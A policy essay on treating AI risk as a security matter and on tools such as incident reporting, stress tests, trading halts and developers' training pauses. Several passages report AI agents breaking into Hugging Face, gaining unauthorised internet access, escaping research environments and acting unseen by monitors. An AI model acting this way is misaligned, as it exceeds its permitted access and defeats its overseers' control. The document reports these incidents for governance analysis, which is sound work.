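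On this view, the energy minister should think more about whose security she invokes than about whether to mention security at all. Other governments might cooperate if she warns that the grid fault endangers people everywhere, but probably not if she warns that it leaves her country behind its rivals.

In all ten cases, somebody invoked human survival, so the study can compare one kind of security claim with another but can't show whether either works better than ordinary politics. A fair test of the label would also need cases like lead in food, which regulators reduced without anyone declaring a threat to humanity.

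Sears's definition of failure also makes it hard to tell whether accepting a security claim leads to good measures. If every great power agreed that climate change threatened human survival and passed emergency laws, but still cut emissions too slowly, Sears would have to record a failure even though the governments had accepted the claim. Nuclear winter, by contrast, counts as a success because the great powers came to take the danger seriously, yet the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads. A researcher studying whether acceptance leads to good measures would have to record acceptance and results separately.

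Some of the classifications are debatable. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield asks whether the treaty against biological weapons was really a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggests that limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which are not on the list, were an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. Reclassifying biological weapons as a failure would leave three successes in ten, while adding the missile limits instead would give five in eleven.

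Cooperation may also be difficult because of the technology itself rather than the security label. Governments may talk about national security most when a technology offers military power, and countries would struggle to cooperate on such technologies whatever anyone called them. An atomic bomb can win a war, but no country gained a military advantage by damaging the ozone layer.

The sample is even smaller for process risks. Only one of the four attempts concerning harm that builds up from ordinary activity succeeded (the one about ozone), compared with three of the five concerning nuclear or biological weapons. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI case is also dated, because Sears defended his dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023), shortly before ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience.

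### Other reasons why warnings fail

Timing may matter as well as rivalry. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work but gives more weight to timing. According to its author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, when the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat. President Truman was only half persuaded that atomic energy should come under international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely recognised, states had organised their defence around nuclear weapons, and giving them up had become costly and difficult.

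Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change before anyone can prove it is dangerous. The grid operators could easily have chosen different products at the start, when they had no evidence of a shared fault. After ten years they might have the evidence, but by then they would have built their control rooms around one system and let the staff who understood the alternatives go. Even a fully justified security label may achieve little at that stage.

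The same author doubts that recognising a threat brings lasting attention. Surveys from the Cold War and more recent years suggest that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most of them did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, unlike unemployment or inflation, and they felt they could do nothing about it. If people can give low priority to something they believe may well kill them, the word "security" alone probably won't hold their attention on a fault that has never caused a blackout.

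### The ozone layer and the climate

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, was thinning badly every spring. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody made or used them to damage the atmosphere, and no single user could have done so.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals. They gave poorer countries more time, later created a fund to help them pay, and tightened the limits repeatedly. They also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, to keep those countries from profiting while others made the cuts. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

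Both sides of the argument about securitization can claim this success. Sears counts it as a case in which a warning that humanity was in danger worked. But diplomats, environment ministries and chemists did nearly all the work, with little help from soldiers or intelligence officers, as defenders of ordinary politics would have advised. The two claims are compatible, because scientists can persuade the public that everyone is in danger without any government claiming emergency powers or keeping its plans secret.

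Security institutions have paid much more attention to climate change. Britain brought it to the UN Security Council in 2007. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate-related risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. China abstained, and India voted against it, arguing that the subject belonged in the UN's climate talks, where every country has a say.

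The resolution would not have cut emissions if adopted. It concerned conflicts that climate change might worsen, such as fights over land and water, and left the cause of climate change to others. Deudney would have recognised this mismatch. Stronger language has not done much either. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who spoke of a "collective suicide pact" and lamented that governments were still not doing enough.

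Ozone depletion and climate change differed in ways that had nothing to do with the security label, so comparing them does not show that the label backfired on the climate. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. People kept using refrigerators, and only the refrigerant inside changed. Fossil fuels, by contrast, still supply most of the world's energy, and some governments depend on them for much of their revenue.

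An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a government acts when it believes that the benefit to its own country exceeds the cost, and that the security label raises the benefit it perceives by half:

- Replacing a chemical costs 2 and brings a benefit of 6. The government acts without the label.
- Giving up a fuel costs 20 and brings a benefit of 8. The label raises the perceived benefit to 12, and the government still does nothing.
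- A measure that costs 10 also brings a benefit of 8. Here the label changes the decision, because 12 is more than 10.

Ozone may have been like the chemical and climate like the fuel. If so, calling the risk a security matter would have made no difference in either case, and we can learn almost nothing about the effect of doing so by comparing them.

The comparison is more useful for predicting which AI risks will be hard to govern, whatever they are called. Grid operators would have to pay for a second supplier of forecasting software, but they could still run a grid, so their reliance on one supplier is a problem like CFCs. Only a few developers make the most capable models, just as only a few companies made CFCs. Asking companies everywhere to automate more slowly looks more like asking them to give up fossil fuels, because there is no cheap substitute and each company or country would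 fear that its rivals would not slow down.

### The same label with different measures

The American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied help show how well measures fit causes. The researchers marked passages in 25 texts with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared. Two official documents differed sharply. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China.

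The executive order also treats AI as a matter of national security, including the danger to critical infrastructure. Yet it was coded for regulation about 13 times as often as for militarization, while the commission's report was coded for militarization about three times as often as for regulation. Calling AI a security matter therefore doesn't determine what a government will do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference reflects the institutions that wrote the texts. They also consider whether the politics of the Trump and Biden administrations explain it, but find the evidence inconclusive.

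The type of document may explain part of the gap. A president uses an executive order to instruct federal agencies, so it contains a lot of regulation. The commission's subject was national security, so its members would probably have written about the armed forces even without using the language of threat.

The sample has other limits. The researchers chose government documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the collection can't show how often officials discuss AI without such language. All the government and technical texts are American, and the press articles come mainly from CNN and *The New York Times*.

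Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells hope that AI will eventually become a normal subject of policy, and point out that many proposals need no security label. For example, a rule requiring developers to report how they train and test large models resembles existing rules for medicines and aircraft. But they think a government would probably have to treat AI as a security matter before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. Although they prefer managing risks, they acknowledge that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to monitor their own behavior.

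### When national security protects other countries too

National security measures can help people outside the country that adopts them. A state that fears biological attack might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders more carefully, and either measure would also make other countries safer. If the United States made its AI companies guard their most advanced models against Chinese spies, terrorists would also find it harder to steal them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore argue that the effect of securitization depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures it takes.

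Their historical example is biological weapons. They say states first gave up their programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a treaty. Sears counts the same treaty as a success for appeals to humanity. Both motives may have mattered, but the case is weak support for either label if each side can claim it. The Soviet Union's cheating suggests that neither motive was enough to make states comply.

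The examples about biology and stolen models involve a possible attacker. Calling a process risk a security matter would help only where a measure against attackers happened to address the process risk too. An intelligence agency might worry that foreign hackers could black out the country by breaking into the one forecasting system that every operator uses. Persuading the operators to buy different products would also protect them against the rare storm, but persuading them to put stronger passwords on the product they already had would not.

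Treating AI risk as a national security matter can also make things worse for everyone by speeding up the race between rival states. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, like Hendrycks and colleagues, think a state might attack a rival's data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in such an arms race.

The security label can also affect domestic rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate national security with leadership in AI create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies have an interest in repeating that argument. Amazon, for instance, told the US government in 2025 that the country's economic and national security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets".

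### American policy since September 2026

In late September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. This suggests that calling AI a security matter is compatible with cooperation, since two rivals that treat it as one still saw a reason to talk. If the channel covers failures as well as attacks, it could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a military operation, and perhaps help both contain a fault that spread across borders. The channel is poorly suited to harm that accumulates slowly, such as a loss of trust or skill over ten years, because there is no single incident to report.

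On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name can mislead because "super intelligence" now covers ordinary AI as well as the vastly superhuman systems it usually describes. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence".

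The signatories accepted outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports. This promise applies even when no hostile actor is involved, so it would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which no person seems to have ordered.

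The accord would do less about systemic failure. Independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and an auditor examining one company's model would have no reason to ask how many hospitals or power grids relied on it. Every system could pass such an audit even as humans gradually lost influence. The accord is also voluntary and appears to have no legal force.

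On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista lists three other senior officials, from the Federal Trade Commission, the defence department and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so AI has the government's attention. But its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, and Trump's announcement did not say what powers it would have.

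Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has compared the Force's task with finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. The comparison could be useful, because financial regulators also study how one bank's failure might bring down others, but it could just as easily lead to a separate risk model for each AI company. *The Task Force Is Real* (White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter relaying POLITICO's reporting, says the Force's charter requires a report within 120 days on subjects including risks, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation. Clayton could examine shared faults under several of these headings, but none requires him to.

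The Justice Department is more explicit about looking for culprits. On 5 November it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its work on AI. The founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), targets misuse by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies "engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of stopping "bad actors at home or abroad", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

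Of these measures, this one comes closest to dealing with accumulated misuse. If criminals used AI to commit 1.2 million small frauds, the cases would be scattered among many prosecutors. The task force can ask those prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, so its staff might notice that hundreds of cases involved the same weakness in one model. They could then press the developer to fix it, which would do more good than another arrest. But the memorandum doesn't require them to look for such patterns. A faulty update that shut down 100 hospitals would also be outside their remit unless someone broke the law.

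The task force also absorbs an earlier group that, according to the White Rabbit Report, the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. The task force is to advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation", and Trump has ruled out federal regulation even though some industry leaders have asked for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* predicted roughly this outcome, but the security label may not be the cause. The department was preparing to challenge state laws nine months before Trump put an intelligence chief in charge of AI, and it might well have continued without that appointment.

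## Whether institutions can detect and interrupt a process in time

A second supplier, a legal duty or an emergency order will protect the power grid only if somebody notices the fault in the forecasting software before the rare storm arrives. People disagree about who should act on process risks, but whoever acts needs a warning early enough to use. For any AI policy, FAS suggests asking whether evidence about a risk is likely to arrive before the risk is locked in, and whether anyone can collect that evidence faster.

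Political institutions may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares them with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Aviation and finance have dealt with hidden or very fast processes for decades, and some of their tools might work for AI. The table gives rough answers to four questions about each tool.

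| Tool | What sets it off? | Does it need a culprit? | Who may act? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting** | An accident or a close call | No, and looking for one can discourage reports | Regulators, and companies that learn from the reports | Days to years |
| **System-wide supervision** | Common exposures and failed stress tests | No | Supervisors with power over individual firms | Months |
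| **Trading halts** | A price that moves past a fixed limit | No | Exchanges, automatically | Seconds to minutes |
| **Developers' pauses** | Dangerous behaviour by a company's own models, or a planned date | No, but the company must examine its own conduct | The company | Minutes to weeks |
| **The UN scientific panel** | Published research | No | Governments, if they choose to | About a year |

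### Reporting accidents that almost happened

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the air traffic controllers had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no regular channel for warning TWA's.

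In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential system for reporting safety problems. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of errors and close calls to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names, publish the useful reports and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

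Accident investigators follow a similar principle. Under international rules, they investigate only to prevent another accident and leave blame and liability to others. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports out of lawsuits for damages. A mechanic who fits the wrong part therefore has less reason to hide the mistake, and investigators can ask why two different parts looked alike.

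Arnold Barnett, a researcher at MIT, estimated that an air passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Reporting can't account for all of this decline, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Nobody has convincingly separated the effect of reporting from the effects of these other changes.

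Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched existing records and counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came fairly close to each other near the airport. In 85 of these cases, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had this data before the collision but had not acted on the pattern.

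### What AI companies have to report

The European Union's Code of Practice gives a signatory two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved, which could take a long time if the effects of a fault are spread thinly over many customers.

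Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the qualifying incidents involve an injury, a death or a catastrophe, which the law defines as harm above a set threshold from a single incident. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been hurt, which is close to a near-miss rule for one type of danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting.

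These rules require a company to report when it learns of a serious event. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI system to read scans, and each averages four patients a month who come to harm because the system misread a scan. A faulty update raises the average to five. No hospital could distinguish this from bad luck, because months with five or six cases are already common. A rule that required a report when one event harmed 50 people would never apply. A trigger based on totals could catch the increase, because the monthly total across all the hospitals would rise from about 400 to about 500.

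Across all the hospitals, however, the monthly total rises from 400 to 500. If the misreadings are independent, the usual monthly total has a standard deviation of about 20. An alarm set at 460 would hardly ever go off by chance, and it would very probably go off in the first month after the update. The alarm can work without a culprit or a serious event, but somebody has to receive every hospital's figures and know which product each hospital uses.

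Raw totals of AI incidents can mislead. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites data from the OECD's incident monitor, in which recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so part of the increase probably reflects greater press interest. People also used AI much more in 2024. If use had grown twentyfold too, the number of incidents per use would have stayed about the same. A useful trigger for intervention would therefore measure harm relative to use.

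Few governments have basic arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same Beijing-based organisation assessed 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, and found "relatively stable" arrangements of this kind in only six. Sixteen had stable arrangements for monitoring signs of risk.

The researchers chose countries at different stages of development that published enough information. For each country, they checked a list of yes-or-no facts in public documents up to the end of August 2026 and converted the answers into one of five grades, the top two of which count as stable. They warn against applying the results to other countries. More than half of the sample is high-income, and high-income countries did better overall, so the share of countries rated stable may well be lower worldwide.

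For incident reporting, a stable grade requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of authorities handling a specific AI incident since 2024. The rules need not cover near misses, so even the six countries may have nothing like aviation's reporting system. The researchers also ignored general cybersecurity rules and treated missing public evidence as a "no", which could make some countries look less prepared than they are. They counted EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy, so some of the six may rely on the same rules.

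### Looking at the whole system at once

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound. But many banks that looked sound had bought similar mortgage investments and relied on the same nervous lenders. Supervisors now also collect data on who lends to whom and who holds the same assets. They run stress tests, in which banks calculate how much they would lose in a severe recession or market fall that the supervisors describe. A bank that would end up with too little capital has to raise more or cut its payments to shareholders.

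Testing firms separately can miss risks that arise from their combined actions. Suppose ten banks each plan to raise $10 billion in a crisis by selling the same kind of bond within a day, in a market that can absorb $20 billion. Each plan is realistic on its own, but together the banks would need to sell $100 billion of bonds, five times what the market can absorb.

In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England tested whether financial firms' plans for a market shock would clash. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms said what they would do after a severe shock. The Bank combined their answers, showed the firms how the shock would develop as a result, and asked again. Some funds had counted on borrowing from banks that did not intend to lend.

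The hospitals could have the same problem. Suppose they belong to four groups, each needing 40 extra doctors to read scans during an outage, and every group plans to get them from the same agency, which has only 40. An inspector who read the plans one at a time would approve all four, but a joint exercise would show within an hour that the groups were relying on the same 40 doctors to fill 160 posts.

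The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in the world's largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most of its members were at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked comparable data and agreed definitions, and found it hard to assess how much firms depended on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models.

In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that trading firms with similar AI models might take similar positions and then all sell at once. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn to profit from market stress and act to cause it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three outside suppliers of AI models that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

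By December 2025 the Bank was also worried about the high share prices of AI companies and the debt financing their data centres. Those are common exposures too, but they concern money invested in AI rather than decisions made by it. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee accused the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of waiting to see what happened, and called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks and would consider the recommendations.

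The committee also complained that the Treasury had not put any technology supplier under direct supervision, a year after gaining the power to do so. EU supervisors had designated 19 such suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, in November 2025.

A supervisor for AI as a whole would need to know which organisations rely on which models, including models hidden inside other companies' products. It would also need test results showing how often supposedly different systems make the same mistake, and details of how long each organisation could manage without its main system and whose help its backup plan assumes. Most governments are far from having this information. The World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for registering and auditing AI systems in six of its 24 countries. It found stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open models in five.

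Bank supervisors can also compare losses with capital, because both are measured in money. A supervisor that discovered half the country's hospitals relied on one AI model would have no agreed measure of how much dependence was too much. It could start by running the joint exercise and requiring the hospitals to fix whatever failed.

### Stopping a market

A five-second pause helped end the worst of the 2010 flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's computers halted trading in E-Mini contracts because further sales threatened to push the price too far at once. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to recover, without anyone having to identify the seller.

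American stock exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market, which dated from the crash of 1987. However, it required a fall of 10% in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell by only about 9%. The authorities therefore tightened the rule and, from 2013, based it on the broader S&P 500 index:

- A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
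- A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

After 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall in the market stops all trading. Individual shares have their own limits. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Trading halts give people time to check what is happening and find buyers, but they may also hasten selling, because investors who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does. Subrahmanyam described this "magnet effect" in a theoretical model in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues also found in a model that a halt rule can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely to reach it.

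In January 2016, a new Chinese rule meant to interrupt stock market falls failed. It stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market after a fall of 7%. On 7 January, shares fell 5% within minutes of opening. Once trading resumed, they took about a minute to reach the 7% limit. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, four trading days after introducing it.

The American rule did better in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered the 7% halt on four days. The market never fell as far as the next limit, 13%, during trading on those days. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading, and found no significant magnet effect. The group was judging its own industry's rule, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts. Still, the two countries' experience suggests that the distance between limits matters,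 because Chinese investors had only two percentage points left in which to sell after the first halt.

Limits on individual shares have also caused trouble. On 24 August 2015, they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares paused, traders struggled to value the funds that held them, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

AI has no equivalent of a share price that everyone can see change by the second. Stopping an AI system can also be more dangerous than halting trading, since investors still own their shares during a halt. When a hospital switches off its AI, patients still need their scans read, so an automatic stop needs a tested fallback. A developer that expects regulators to freeze training above some level of capability might also rush to finish a training run first, which would be a magnet effect.

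Few governments have experience stopping or restricting AI systems. Five of 24 countries met the World Internet Conference's standard for controlling deployment, which required an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024.

### The developers' own pauses

In 2026 AI companies repeatedly stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have a critical level of hacking ability.

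The pause was partial. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and later said it had restarted the run on 28 August. Meanwhile, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI also changed how it stops work. Before the July breach, tests had continued despite warning signs. Automated monitors now watch its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible rule for a fast process because the teams don't have to agree that the threat is real before they pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring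 adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

In September another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Public reports are somewhat unclear about what triggered it, since the headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* points to a different incident.

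OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, but they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times. By November, OpenAI could stop a model within 35 seconds of deciding to do so, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

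At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November it went further and postponed its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

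| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggered it** | The Hugging Face breach and signs of Astra's hacking ability | A model that gained limited internet access | No incident; a wish for stronger safeguards first |
| **How long it lasted** | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| **Position in early December 2026** | Over | Over, with internet access blocked | Still in force, and Anthropic may extend it |

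Each company decided for itself when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work that would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but OpenAI itself decides what is unacceptable. In UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller research continues and will make up for some of the delay.

The 14-day wait is relevant to process risks despite being short, because it applies to every new model and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait also becomes less adequate as development speeds up. UNN reports that a METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

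### Watching from the United Nations

The UN's scientific panel on AI works much more slowly, reporting once a year. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They serve as individual experts, and military AI is outside their mandate.

The panel published a preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts on 1 July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for the first global dialogue on AI governance. About two weeks later, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, which no yearly assessment could have helped with.

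A yearly report is better suited to slow harm. If the panel measured the same things each year, such as how many public services could run without AI or how far people's skills had declined, it could show a trend that each country alone would see only as a local problem. But the panel depends on others' research, and many of these things have barely been studied.

Governments would also have to warn each other between reports. The World Internet Conference found that 14 of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, but only seven had them for sharing information about AI risks across borders and holding joint exercises.

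### Slow harm, silent witnesses and rivals

The tools that work fastest need an obvious signal, and slow harm may never give one. If doctors gradually become unable to work without AI, no single day will mark the change, but the decline in their skill can be measured. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed. A health ministry could still repeat such a test every year and decide in advance how large a decline would require action.

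The alarm must go off early enough for institutions to respond. In the earlier model of accumulating damage, society breaks down when damage passes 15, and stronger repair prevents this if it takes effect by period 14. If a government needs five periods to act, an alarm that goes off when damage passes 12 is early enough, because that first happens in period 9. If it needs ten periods, the alarm must go off by period 4, when damage is only 6.9.

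An alarm set at 6 would do that, but it would also go off in a society that repaired 20% of its damage each period, where damage would never rise above 10 and no emergency action was needed. Slow institutions must therefore accept more false alarms or become faster, for example by preparing their response in advance, as stock exchanges do.

Fear of liability can also keep people quiet. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on incidents that the company had acknowledged to investigators, which has probably made other developers' lawyers wary of similar admissions. To reduce this fear in aviation, reports go to an agency that can't punish anyone, and protection covers honest mistakes but not crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect the report itself while letting prosecutors prove their case from other evidence. It should not excuse a company from telling victims.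 By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations needed that information regardless of how the company fared in court.

AI developers may have less reason than pilots to report faults. Pilots fear losing their licences, but they also share the danger of the next flight, whereas a developer may worry more about its share price than about a fault that mainly harms other people. If employees could report directly to an outside body, reporting would depend less on the company's willingness to disclose faults. California already protects some of these employees against retaliation.

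A pause by one company does little to interrupt a race. In August, when OpenAI had stopped some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. How long a company can pause without falling behind depends on its lead. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, but it would put a company with a one-month lead two weeks behind.

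A company can still fix its own containment failures by pausing, whatever its rivals do, and this was useful after the Hugging Face breach. Pauses may also spread. Anthropic announced its own pause in the same month that it had denied needing to slow down, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay within hours. According to UA.News, however, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans and did not announce a matching delay.

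During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on. Regulators later required any pause in trading a share to apply on every American exchange at once. Amodei now wants federal law to govern the pace of AI development for a similar reason, because he thinks voluntary measures will never bind everyone. A federal law would still leave out developers in other countries, and the Trump administration has so far refused to regulate American ones.
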